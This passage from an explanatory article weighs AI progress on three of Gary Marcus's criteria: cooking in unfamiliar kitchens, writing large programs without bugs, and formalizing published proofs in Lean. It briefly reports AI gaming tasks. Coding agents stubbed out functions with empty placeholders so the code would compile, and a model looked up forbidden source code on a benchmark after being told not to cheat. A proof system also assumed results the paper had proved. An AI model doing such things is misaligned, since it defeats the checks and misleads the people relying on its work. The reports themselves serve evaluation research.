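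Robots are still far from reliable enough. Figure's robot failed in 44 per cent of its attempts at tidying, folding and bed-making, and Barnett allows a robot cook to fail in 1 per cent. To reach 1 per cent by the end of 2029, companies would have to halve the failure rate about every seven months, while also moving from handling toys and towels to handling food. Nobody has published a long enough series of comparable tests to show whether failures are falling that fast.

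In September 2025, the 302 forecasters who had answered Barnett's question put the chance of a yes at 26 per cent. That was before robots completed Holson's challenges and before Figure's trial, so a somewhat higher estimate might be reasonable now. But 26 per cent is far below the 99 per cent that forecasters gave to AI reading a novel.

### Has AI met the criterion?

On the strict reading, which requires success in every kitchen, no robot is close, and no human cook would pass either.

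The answer is also no on the ordinary reading of the criterion. A competent cook can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a decent dinner nearly every time, at a reasonable speed. The best published result for robots in unfamiliar homes is a 56 per cent success rate at chores that involve no food, heat or knives. Of the first three criteria on Marcus's list, this is the one AI is furthest from meeting.

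AI probably hasn't met the criterion on the lenient reading either, but it is much closer. Robots have tidied kitchens they had never seen, made espresso on a machine they had practised with, and learned to load an air fryer with some coaching. Nobody appears to have shown a robot cooking a proper dish from raw ingredients in a stranger's kitchen without help, even once. A single uncut video of a robot making an omelette under those conditions would be enough, and it would not be very surprising to see one before 2029.

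## Can AI write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language request?

AI has improved much faster at programming than at cooking, probably in large part because it can retry code so easily. It can run faulty code, read the error message and try again hundreds of times a day, while a robot that burns the butter needs new butter before it can try again. In 2022, AI assistants suggested a few lines of code at a time. By 2026, teams of agents were writing programs of 100,000 lines or more, so length is no longer the hard part of Marcus's fourth criterion.

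### Four conditions in one sentence

Marcus's four conditions are length, a reliable absence of bugs, a request in ordinary language or from a non-expert user, and no gluing together of libraries. The "or" helps Musk because Marcus predicted that AI would fail by both routes, so success by either would prove him wrong. For example, an AI could meet the third condition by working from fifty pages of careful English written by an expert.

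On Manifold, vluzko allows the AI's code as many bugs as a human programmer's. If one has many small bugs and the other a few serious ones, he will go by his own impression of which is better. He also relaxed the condition about libraries because he didn't know what Marcus meant by it, and wondered whether Marcus wanted 10,000 lines of assembly, which is close to machine code and laborious to write. He will accept code that uses libraries no more than programmers normally do.

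He also lets the AI ask follow-up questions, run tests and submit more than once, much as a hired consultant would. It only has to handle typical projects, such as a website, and is allowed to fail at highly secure code. In July 2025 traders gave this version of the criterion an 80 per cent chance.

vluzko has a point when he calls "bug-free" untestable. A function that adds two 32-bit numbers (whole numbers up to about four billion) has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 585 years to get through them all. Testers have to make do with a small selection, and there may be a bug somewhere in the rest.

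### How rare would bugs have to be?

Suppose bugs are scattered at random through a program, with d bugs left per 1,000 lines after testing and fixing. A 10,000-line program then has 10d bugs on average, and the chance that it has none is e^(−10d).

| Bugs left per 1,000 lines | Average in 10,000 lines | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 95% |

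For 19 out of 20 programs to be free of bugs, the code can average only about one bug in every 200,000 lines. Real bugs tend to cluster in the difficult parts of a program, which makes perfect programs somewhat more common than the table suggests for the same average rate. But the clustering would have to be extreme for a programmer who averages one bug in every 1,000 lines to get 19 out of 20 programs right.

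### Translating half a million lines

The largest AI-written program with a public count of its faults is a translation of Bun, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser and gets over 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes how AI agents translated its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. Programmers have to release memory by hand in Zig, and Bun kept crashing because some part of it used memory that another part had already released. Sumner wanted to get rid of these bugs, and Rust's compiler, the software that turns source code into a runnable program, rejects most code that could cause them.

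Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. He spent about three hours discussing with the model how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and turned the discussion into a guide. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version and two others looked for reasons it was wrong. The reviewers saw the new code but not the writer's reasoning, so they were less likely to repeat its mistakes.

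None of the code worked at first. One stage produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which Sumner divided among 64 agents running at once. The agents then ran Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in, and fixed whatever failed. Every test passed after 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

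He spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and changing their instructions when something went wrong. Early on, agents working in the same folder kept undoing each other's changes. Later, when he asked them to make the code compile, they replaced troublesome functions with empty placeholders to get it to compile. A non-expert might not have noticed either problem.

By July 2026 users and developers had found 19 regressions, things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one. Sumner says his team has fixed them all. One came from a line that checks a condition and adds a file to a list. In Zig the line always runs, but Rust leaves its counterpart out of the finished product, so the file was never added. The code compiled, looked right and worked in the developers' test version.

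Nineteen regressions in 535,496 lines is about 0.035 per 1,000 lines. At that rate, a 10,000-line program would have no bugs about 70 per cent of the time. The rate is very good by ordinary standards, but it is seven times the rate needed for 95 per cent. It is also a minimum, because it includes only new bugs found by July, and the agents also copied some old ones. One of these was an indexing mistake that had caused no trouble in the Zig code, but another error in the translation made it crash real projects.

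Sumner reports that the new release fixes 128 reproducible bugs from the old version, from memory leaks to help text in the wrong colour. Developers have had years to find bugs in the old code but only weeks in the new, so the two versions' bug counts aren't directly comparable. Still, the counts make it hard to argue that the agents' code was less reliable than the code it replaced.

Sumner is describing his employer's product, but outsiders can check parts of his account. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) searched his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found a Bun version number later than any public release. This supports Sumner's claim that Anthropic was already shipping the Rust version to customers.

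Bun is more than fifty times as long as Marcus required. But Marcus wanted AI to work from ordinary language, and the agents worked from half a million lines of existing code, which already specified almost everything the program should do.

### Rebuilding a program without seeing its code

*MirrorCode* tests whether an AI agent can recreate a program without seeing its source code. Epoch AI developed it with METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete on its own. The agent can run the original program and gets its documentation and some example tests, but has to write its own version from scratch. All 25 programs take typed commands and print text, so a computer can compare the two versions' output character by character.

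Epoch AI hides an average of 34 per cent of the tests until the agent has finished, because an agent that could see every test might cheat by storing the right answers in a table. It also runs the agent's program somewhere that has no copy of the original, so that the program can't pass its work to the original. The agent has no internet access, so it can't look up the source code or download libraries, which also satisfies Marcus's fourth condition. A solution counts only if it passes every test.

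Epoch's main example is gotree, a biology toolkit with more than 40 commands, whose original version has about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. The best AI versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case of a command for editing dates. That failure means the AI did not solve gotree under Epoch's rule, though few users would notice the fault.

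One failure in 2,001 random trials would show, at 95 per cent confidence, that a program fails less than about once in 420 uses. The evidence here is weaker because the agent could see most of the tests and correct its code until it passed them. Only the hidden tests are good evidence of how the program would handle new input.

When Epoch launched the benchmark in June 2026, Opus 4.7 solved 56 per cent of tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 32 per cent, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode*. All the models reliably rebuilt the small programs, but none rebuilt any of the largest. One attempt at a large program ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. Even failed attempts usually passed at least 90 per cent of the tests. Epoch thinks the best models a year earlier would have scored about 30 per cent.

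Epoch has since dropped the small programs from its leaderboard. Agents must now rebuild 15 medium and large ones in two programming languages, usually Go and Ada. Ada is much less common, so models' training data contains fewer examples of it. Each agent attempts every task three times, with up to seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt, and its score is the average success rate. That is a better measure of whether AI can do this "reliably" than the best of several attempts would be. Because the programs and budgets are different, scores on the new leaderboard can't be compared with those from the launch.

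Contamination is a concern here too, since the original programs are open source and the models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch screened for signs that models had memorised the code. The models rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild some that they seemed to have memorised. Memorisation may have helped, but it doesn't seem to explain most of the success.

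A perfect score would mean that the new program behaved just like the old one, bugs included. If the original miscounts something, the copy has to miscount it in the same way. This makes the test harder than normal programming in one respect, because no customer would ask for that. A software engineer who tried some of the tasks as a human comparison didn't recall ever passing every test. So 56 per cent may be better than most programmers could do by hand, though one person's recollection is weak evidence for that.

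### Why did the same model score zero on ProgramBench?

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) set nine models a very similar task, but the results differed sharply. The models had to rebuild 200 programs, from small utilities to the video software FFmpeg and the database SQLite. No model fully rebuilt any of them. Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95 per cent of the tests on 3 per cent of the programs.

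The lack of feedback is a likelier explanation than length, which can't be the main reason because half of the programs have fewer than 8,635 lines. MirrorCode's agents can check their work against most of the tests, but ProgramBench's agents see none and have to guess which of a program's behaviours the tests cover. Many also seem to have stopped early. They could take up to 1,000 steps, but GPT-5.4 averaged only 16 model calls per program and Opus 4.7 only 93, at an average cost of $3.81. Opus 4.7's work on gotree cost 66 times as much.

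The pass mark is also strict, because the agent has to pass every test and the typical program has 770. An agent with a 99.9 per cent chance of passing each test would still fail more than half the time, if the tests were independent. Yang and colleagues warn that the share of tests passed doesn't reliably show how much of a program works, since even one failure may reveal a fundamental flaw. A failure may also reflect only a trivial difference in an error message.

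Critics have questioned whether some of the tasks are possible. Another AI wrote the tests with access to each program's source code, which the agents being judged could not read. Yang and colleagues checked all 200 tasks and reported that every command used in the tests appeared in the documentation. But critics say the tests for seqtk, a tool for biological sequences, cover two commands missing from the documentation the agents received.

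On 12 May, six days after the date on the paper, Lieret (2026), one of its lead authors, announced that GPT-5.5 had solved one of the 200 tasks, the first any model had solved. It did so in C at one setting and in Python at another, which suggests that it wasn't just reproducing a memorised solution. The score is still very low. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* offers 50 replacement tasks, with more checks for duplicate tests, faulty set-ups, opportunities to cheat and unfairness.

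As another check on memorisation, Yang and colleagues made the models use a different language from the original program's, so that they couldn't reproduce its code. Opus 4.7 did noticeably worse, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2 points, perhaps because the languages they used instead suited them better. In a separate trial, the researchers allowed internet access but told the models not to cheat. A panel of AI judges concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had cheated on 36 per cent of the programs. Most of the cheating in this trial involved looking up the source code. The judges often disagreed with each other, so the true figure is uncertain, but the risk of cheating explains why both tests keep agents offline.

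The two tests' results are less contradictory than they look from the headline scores. Agents often produce a nearly perfect copy of a medium-sized program when they can check their work and have the money and time to keep going, but they tend to stop too soon when they have to decide for themselves when they have finished. Marcus's criterion is closer to the second situation, because someone who asks for a new program in plain language probably won't supply hundreds of tests with the request.

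### A C compiler from a page of instructions

An experiment at Anthropic started from something more like a plain-language request. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini describes asking 16 agents to write a compiler for the programming language C. He asked for a compiler written from scratch in Rust that was compatible with the widely used compiler GCC and could compile the Linux operating system. He specified some of the design but left most of it to the agents.

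Over two weeks in early 2026, agents using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler of about 100,000 lines for just under $20,000. They had no internet access and used only Rust's standard library. The compiler can build a working version of Linux for three kinds of processor, and it can compile the computer game *Doom*. It passes 99 per cent of the tests in most of the suites that programmers use to check C compilers.

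Carlini left the coding to the agents but put a lot of work into testing it. He collected test suites, watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. He explains that the tests had to be almost perfect because the agents would otherwise solve the wrong problem. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug while compiling Linux, he had GCC compile most of the system and the new compiler do the rest. If the result failed to run, the fault had to be in the part the new compiler had handled. This let different agents look for different bugs.

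The compiler has many known faults. It can't produce the compact code that one stage of starting Linux requires on ordinary PC processors, so it uses GCC for that stage. The agents' assembler and linker, which do the last steps of turning code into a runnable program, were still buggy. Programs built with the compiler run more slowly than those GCC produces with all its optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked.

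Chris Lattner, who created several well-known compilers and programming languages, reviewed the code. In a passage that Willison quotes, he called it "a competent textbook implementation", something like the work of a strong undergraduate team. That is high praise for a program ten times longer than Marcus required, but it doesn't show that the code is bug-free, since compilers written by undergraduates have bugs.

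The agents also had more information than Carlini's outline gave them. C has a detailed published standard, the models' training data included many C compilers, and the agents could use GCC to find the right answer. Few requests for new software come with a finished version to compare against.

### What if nobody has the right answer?

Yang and colleagues compare running the original program to asking a product manager, the person who decides what a piece of software should do, how it ought to behave in a particular case. Copying a program is much easier than working from a product manager's answers, because the original can be run as often as needed and its behavior is exact and stays the same from week to week. A product manager can be vague, tire of questions or give a different answer later.

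Suppose a hairdresser asks an AI for a program that lets customers book online and cancel if they need to. The program lets someone cancel five minutes before an appointment, and the hairdresser loses the money. Whether this is a bug depends on what she wanted, and she may not have thought about late cancellations until one happened. A good programmer would have asked her about them first. But a 10,000-line program involves hundreds of such questions, and the AI has to recognise the few that matter, because nobody will answer them all.

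Tests also help less here, because an AI that has misunderstood the request will probably write tests based on the same misunderstanding, and its program will pass them. In MirrorCode, the right answers come from the original program, so a misunderstanding shows up as a failed test.

On the other hand, thousands of different programs would suit the hairdresser, who doesn't care how the error messages are worded. Tests that require AI to copy a program's output character by character may therefore make it look worse at writing everyday software than it is, even though they leave out the difficulty of finding out what people want.

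SlopCodeBench is closer to ordinary software development, because agents build a program in stages from written requirements and have to keep extending their own earlier code. It has 36 problems with 196 checkpoints. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of late 2026, passed 16.3 per cent of checkpoints on the strictest measure and 69.4 per cent on the measure for core features. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 14.3 and 74.0 per cent. Current models usually get the main features working but seldom get everything right, and a user might not notice the first fault for weeks.

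The requirements in such a test still come from experts. To test the other half of Marcus's condition, researchers could ask people who can't program to describe software they need, then have an AI build it for half of them and a professional build it for the rest. After everyone had used their programs for a month or two, independent testers who didn't know who had built each one could count the faults. The testers would also have to ask the users what they had meant, since some of the worst faults would be features that worked perfectly but weren't what the users wanted.

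### Could a proof rule out bugs?

Testing can't show that a program has no bugs, but a mathematical proof sometimes can. In this approach, called formal verification, someone first uses an unambiguous formal language to state what the program should do. The programmer, or the AI, then writes the code along with a proof that it will do this for every possible input. A separate program checks the proof step by step. The proof that a function adds two numbers correctly can cover all 2⁶⁴ inputs without trying any of them, just as a proof in algebra covers every number.

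Verification suits AI well because the AI doesn't have to be reliable. It can make a thousand bad attempts, and the checker will reject them all until one is right. Marcus expected Musk to need verified code, which is the only realistic way to meet the "bug-free" requirement as written.

Bun's move to Rust is a limited example. Rust's compiler rules out certain memory mistakes, except in sections that the programmer marks as "unsafe". About 4 per cent of the new Bun's code is in such sections, often because it has to work with libraries in other languages. The compiler does not check that a program does its job, and the 19 regressions got past it because most of them were not memory mistakes. For example, it could not detect that a file was missing from a list.

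Full verification has the same weakness on a larger scale, since a proof shows only that the code matches the specification. For example, if the specification for a program that sorts a list of names requires only that the output be in alphabetical order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list is never out of order. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same names as the input, each the same number of times. Leaving out that requirement is an easy mistake to spot in a one-line specification, but similar omissions are harder to spot in the specification for a 10,000-line program, which could run to many pages.

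Someone would also have to translate the original request into the formal language. If the AI does it, the hairdresser can't read the translation to check it. Her program could then be proven to match the translation and still handle late cancellations in a way she didn't want. Proofs work best for software whose purpose is easy to state exactly, and would help much less with a booking system than with a compression program, where unpacking a file must always give back the original.

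### How close is AI to meeting the criterion?

AI has not yet met the criterion on a strict reading. The rebuilt gotree has one known fault, the translated Bun had 19 and the C compiler has many, and these are some of the best results anyone has published. Human programmers don't reliably write 10,000 lines without a bug either. Verified code might one day meet the strict criterion for programs with a simple, exact purpose.

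On the ordinary reading, which is also vluzko's, AI probably matches a competent programmer when someone has already specified the program exactly. Agents translated Bun with few known regressions, and they rebuild medium-sized programs to a standard that a person would struggle to reach by hand. But Marcus specified a plain-language request, and there is much less evidence that AI can work from one. SlopCodeBench scores suggest that AI still gets details wrong most of the time, though it is hard to know how bad that is without a human score on the same problems. Experts also helped a lot with the two largest projects. AI may already be as good as a typical hired programmer at typical jobs of this size, but nobody has shown it in a fair comparison.

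AI has met the criterion if a lenient reading counts a working program with minor faults as a success. AI wrote the C compiler, which is well over 10,000 lines long, from a plain-language description and without outside libraries. Someone who insisted on a perfect program could still object, though it would not be surprising now if AI wrote a program of that length that passed every test anyone had thought of.

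Of the four criteria so far, this is the one where whether AI has met it depends most on how it is read. vluzko's version looks likely to resolve yes by the end of 2029, and the traders' estimate of 80 per cent now seems low because it predates all of the results above. Marcus could accept all of those results and still argue that they don't meet his own version, which requires the code to be "bug-free".

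## Can AI turn any published proof into a form a computer can check?

Marcus's fifth criterion is the only one for which software can do most of the judging. A proof assistant checks the logic of a translated proof, and a person only has to confirm that it proves the same theorem as the paper.

Mathematicians usually rely on each other to find mistakes, which can take months. In June 1993 Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic recounts that two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap. Wiles spent about a year repairing it, partly with his former student Richard Taylor.

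### What a proof assistant does

A proof assistant checks proofs written in a formal language, where every symbol has one exact meaning. Most recent AI work uses Lean, though Isabelle and Rocq are also proof assistants. Lean has a small program called the kernel, which applies fixed logical rules to each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

Most formal proofs build on work that has already been formalized. Lean's users share a library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib, which a new proof can use as a paper cites a textbook. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) puts Mathlib at about two million lines, written by more than 600 people since 2017.

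Take the fact that the sum of two even numbers is even. A textbook would write the numbers as 2k and 2m, and point out that their sum is 2(k + m). In Lean, using Mathlib, the same proof looks like this:

```
theorem even_add_even (a b : ℤ)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by rw [hk, hm]; ring⟩
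```

The first three lines state the theorem that if two whole numbers, a and b, are each twice some whole number (∃ means "there is"), then a + b is also twice some whole number. The last three lines are the proof, which takes k and m from the assumptions, gives k + m as the required number, and calls a tool named "ring" to do the algebra.

Someone who can't yet prove the theorem can still state it by writing "sorry" in place of the last three lines. Lean accepts this with a warning that the proof is missing. Stating and proving this theorem are both easy, but a research theorem may take dozens of definitions to state and thousands of lines to prove.

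### From a paper to a checked proof

Autoformalization means having software do all this. *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does it for whole papers, using agents that run OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra. One agent reads the paper, lists its definitions, lemmas (smaller results used along the way) and theorems, and records which ones depend on which. It also has to write down assumptions that the paper states only once, perhaps at the start of a section, and definitions that the paper uses but never gives.

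A second agent translates each definition and statement into Lean. A third compares the translation with the original and sends it back until it finds no errors. The system then freezes the statement, because an agent could otherwise make a hard proof easier by changing the theorem. The system may still add an assumption if, after repeated failures, an agent concludes that the statement lacks one.

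Published proofs also skip steps that readers can fill in, but Lean needs every step. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The original sphere-packing proof uses integrals along paths in the complex plane without specifying the paths, because any suitable path gives the same answer. Lean needs a definite path. The team chose paths made of straight lines at right angles because Mathlib already had the theorem they needed for rectangles.

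An AI may also have to build theory that Mathlib lacks, and this can be most of the work. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) examines 281 theorems that GPT-6 Astra had proved in Lean. Astra introduced new definitions in 73 per cent of its solutions, and 94 per cent of the proof code went into supporting results rather than the theorem itself.

Finally, the agent repairs whatever Lean rejects. As with programming, being able to retry makes a large difference. When Arnal and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 230 theorems, it proved 6 with a single answer for each and no tools, and 163 when it could search the library, run Lean and correct its mistakes.

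### What Lean's approval guarantees

If Lean is working properly and accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms. But Lean once appeared to accept a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem only a few lines long. The security company Trail of Bits explains in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) that Lean had two ways of cutting a piece out of a string of text, which gave different answers in one extreme case. That made it possible to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

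The false proof used an option that makes Lean rely on its compiler as well as its kernel, and the kernel was not at fault. Lean lists this extra assumption when a user checks which axioms a proof depends on. The Lean team finished fixing the bug five days after the report. Careful testers also run a second, independent checker, as Arnal and colleagues did.

Mistakes in the statement are a bigger problem, because no kernel can detect them. One paper that Bai and colleagues' system translated includes a remark that if a certain property holds, a moving point settles down to a solution. The agents produced a theorem that assumes the property and concludes that it holds. Lean accepted the theorem, which is true but proves nothing about the moving point, and the agent assigned to compare it with the paper missed the mistake.

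People make such mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) translated the main theorems of 50 papers by hand and reviewed each translation in depth. They then asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for errors, and the models found real ones in 11 of the 50. AI can evidently help with this checking, but a person still has to decide whether it is right.

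Marcus also asked for AI to convert published proofs, which is a little different from proving published theorems. An AI that proves a theorem in its own way shows that the theorem is true, but not that the paper's argument works. Bai and colleagues' reviewers compared only the statements with the papers, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that AI can convert the papers' proofs.

### Three versions of the test

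Marcus's proof test now has three versions, which differ mainly in how many failures they allow and how much theory the AI has to build.

| | Marcus, 2022 | Manifold | Brundage bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | Any in the literature | Those posted to arXiv's mathematics categories in 2029 | 20 papers from different areas |
| Success required | "Arbitrary" proofs, with no figure | 75% | 20 out of 20 |
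| Background theory not yet in a library | AI must build it | AI must build it | Only what a limited number of extra pages covers |
| Deadline | 2029 | End of 2029 | End of 2027 |

Marcus's own wording is the hardest to satisfy because it covers every area and period of mathematics. The only thing that makes it easier is the lack of a limit on time or money.

vluzko's version on Manifold, with its pass mark of 75 per cent, covers only new papers from arXiv, the website where mathematicians share their work, usually before a journal has accepted it. New papers are easier to read than a scan of a nineteenth-century article in obsolete notation, but more of them will contain errors that no referee has found. He counts proofs rather than papers, which also helps the AI, because a two-line lemma then counts as much as a main theorem.

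The version in the Brundage bet came from a discussion between the mathematician Daniel Litt, who had raised concerns about the task, and Davis, who first framed it. According to Marcus's footnote to the bet, a paper qualifies only if everything it cites is already in a formal library, or if the AI can trace the citations back to one by reading at most N more pages. He gives N as "TBA". This condition removes much of the hardest work, but the AI still can't fail on any paper. It would have to succeed on 96.6 per cent of such papers to have an even chance of getting 20 in a row.

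The choice of N could decide the result. Browning and colleagues' collection includes several easily stated theorems about finite groups whose proofs rely on a classification that runs to more than ten thousand pages and that nobody has formalized. The judges could not choose those papers if N were 100, but they could if it were 20,000, and an AI might then have to formalize the whole classification to pass.

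### The big projects of 2025 and 2026

Math, Inc. makes an autoformalization agent called Gauss, whose first well-known result, in September 2025, was a formalization of the strong prime number theorem. The ordinary theorem says that there are roughly x/ln x primes below a large number x, and the strong form limits how far off the estimate can be. According to Lichtman and Han's *Gauss* (2025), Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao had set the challenge in January 2024 of formalizing the strong form in Lean. Gauss wrote most of the statements and proofs, while people provided what Math, Inc. calls "scaffolding" and reviewed key lemmas. Tildes' *Introducing Gauss, an agent for autoformalization* quotes the company as saying this took three weeks.

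Loeffler and Stoll mention that Song and Yao had already announced a formalization, in the proof assistant Isabelle, of the prime number theorem with a similar limit on the error, so Gauss's achievement was to do most of the work quickly. People usually formalize a large theorem by writing a blueprint, a detailed plan that splits the proof into small goals, and sharing out the goals. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Kontorovich describes software engineers who volunteered a few hours at weekends to prove one goal each.

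Gauss's next big project was formalizing Maryna Viazovska's Fields Medal-winning proof of the densest way to pack equal spheres in eight dimensions. Hariharan and colleagues had started this work in March 2024. By the time Gauss took over, they had written a blueprint and about 20,000 lines of Lean, including the definitions and the statement of the main theorem. Gauss finished the formalization in five days. According to Math, Inc., the project's human team had expected to need another six months.

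Gauss then spent two weeks on the proof for 24 dimensions. Math, Inc. says Gauss received only the original paper for this proof. This is much closer to what Marcus asked for, although Gauss could reuse definitions and techniques from the eight-dimensional proof.

The largest project is Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026. It used dozens of agents running an internal model about as capable as Claude Fable 5.1. At first, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which theorems depend on which, so each agent can see what still needs proving. The agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform. Tianyi Peng, who led the work, gave only occasional instructions,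 such as which major result to finish next.

| Project | Lines of Lean | AI's time | Human help | Who examined it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prime number theorem | 25,000 | 3 weeks | Scaffolding, review of key lemmas | Math, Inc. |
| Sphere packing, 8 dimensions | 60,000 | 5 days | Blueprint, definitions, 20,000 lines | The project's human team |
| Sphere packing, 24 dimensions | About 200,000 with the 8-dimensional proof | 2 weeks | The original paper | Math, Inc. |
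| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 11 days | Occasional instructions | Kevin Buzzard |

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading his own five-year project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he reports that he compiled Anthropic's code, ran a tool that compares the final theorem with the intended statement, and found that "it checks out." His check is stronger evidence than Anthropic's own word, though the code, at 13 million lines, is too long for anyone to read.

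AI-written code can be clumsy. Hariharan and colleagues found that Gauss repeated itself, wrote proofs hundreds of lines long, and included a proof that 4 = 2 + 2. Gauss's argument follows the blueprint, which differs slightly from Viazovska's original, and the team is still working out how closely. These issues don't affect whether the theorem is true, but they matter to people who want to reuse the code or know whether the AI converted the published proof.

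Other companies have focused on proving theorems that are already stated formally. Arnal and colleagues count Harmonic's Aristotle among the systems that can solve olympiad and research-level problems. An autoformalizer needs that skill, but it also has to translate the theorem's statement and follow someone else's argument.

OpenAI's collection of 722 manuscripts, published in October 2026, is also of limited use here. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that many of the proofs come with Lean versions, and that OpenAI admits some of the others could contain errors. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* adds that the company will publish more Lean versions as they become available. Without knowing how many proofs OpenAI tried to formalize, nobody can calculate a success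 rate. AI also wrote these proofs, so they don't show how well it can formalize proofs written by people.

OpenAI did publish complete Lean proofs for a smaller batch of ten results in August. Quartz (2026) reports that they contain no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step. But OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the company's staff helped to formalize the proofs.

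### How often does it work on ordinary papers?

The big projects are demonstrations, so they show what is possible but not how often AI succeeds. Fermat's Last Theorem also has an unusually simple statement, so it is easy to confirm that the formal version of it is right. Most research papers need many more definitions, and any of them could be formalized incorrectly.

Bai and colleagues' experiment is the closest to Marcus's criterion. They ran their system on 20 papers about mathematical optimization. Lean accepted every project without a missing step. Experts then compared each definition and theorem with the original and judged 473 of 494 (95.7 per cent) faithful. But the 21 mistakes were spread over seven papers, so the system got only 13 papers (65 per cent) entirely right. Whether a system passes a 75 per cent test can therefore depend on whether the test counts individual results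 or whole papers.

The conditions were also favourable, because all the papers came from one fairly narrow field and the researchers had first built a library of background results for it, partly from a standard textbook. The experiment therefore resembles the Brundage version of the test, except that the Brundage version requires papers from different areas.

Browning and colleagues give a better idea of how AI does across mathematics. They looked at all 207 papers that the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the leading journals in pure mathematics, published between 2020 and mid-2026. Over ten months they stated the main theorems of 50 papers in Lean, starting with the easiest to state, and then invited anyone to submit formal proofs. Within seven weeks, AI systems proved 40 of the 50. One system, Axiom Prover from Axiom Math, proved all 40.

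That is a remarkable result for theorems of this standard. However, people had written all the theorem statements, and the organisers did not control how much human help or computing power each entrant used. The amount of human help is hard to judge from outside. Axiom's *Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes*, for example, lists more than 40 people as contributors.

Arnal and colleagues ran a more controlled test on 341 theorems from 24 advanced texts, most of them university course materials. They chose theorems that Mathlib did not already cover. Each model received a formal statement and the ordinary proof, with a budget of up to $200 per theorem. Astra proved 281 theorems, or 82 per cent. There were 59 that none of the nine models proved.

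More attempts would not have helped much. The researchers ran two of the models three times each on a sample of 72 theorems, and each model got the same result all three times on 69 of them. Failures in this kind of work seem to depend much more on the theorem than on luck, so the result of a test on 20 papers would depend heavily on which papers the judges chose.

### Areas that the library barely covers

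Mathlib is much more ready in some areas of mathematics than in others. Browning and colleagues stated the main theorems of 8 of the 13 *Annals* papers in combinatorics and 20 of the 50 in number theory, but only 2 of the 29 on partial differential equations and none of the 16 on Lie groups and related topics. They write that theorems in several areas, including Riemannian and symplectic geometry, are often "essentially impossible to even state right now".

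They rated each paper from 1 to 5 by how hard its main theorem would be to state, and 74 of the 207 got a 4 or 5. If an AI failed on all of those and succeeded on the rest, it would score 64 per cent, below Manifold's threshold of 75. *Annals* papers probably rely on more advanced theory than the average paper, so the share of papers this hard may be smaller on arXiv as a whole.

AI might fill these gaps quickly. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, has said that adding fewer than 1,000 definitions would let the library cover most modern research. Buzzard noted that Anthropic's agents developed whole areas of number theory on the way to Fermat's Last Theorem. AI already manages one library, Tau Ceti. But a faulty definition undermines every theorem that uses it, so Browning and colleagues want someone to review each definition carefully before it is used.

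In some areas, the way papers are written makes this harder. A "solution" of a differential equation can mean several different things, and Browning and colleagues found that authors often don't specify which they mean, because experts can tell from the context. An AI translating such a paper has to go beyond the literal text, as Marcus wanted it to do with novels.

### What if the paper is wrong?

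Seven of the 50 *Annals* theorems were false as printed, because the authors had left out an assumption. Most of these omissions were trivial. For example, one theorem puts an upper limit on a positive number, and the limit contains the factor log ℓ. When ℓ is 1, log ℓ is 0, so the limit is 0, which is impossible for a positive number. Requiring ℓ to be at least 2 fixes the theorem.

A good translator would add the condition and mention it. But an AI allowed to add assumptions may add too many. In one case, Bai and colleagues' system assumed key facts that the paper had proved. Lean would accept either this or an honest correction, so an expert has to compare the result with the paper.

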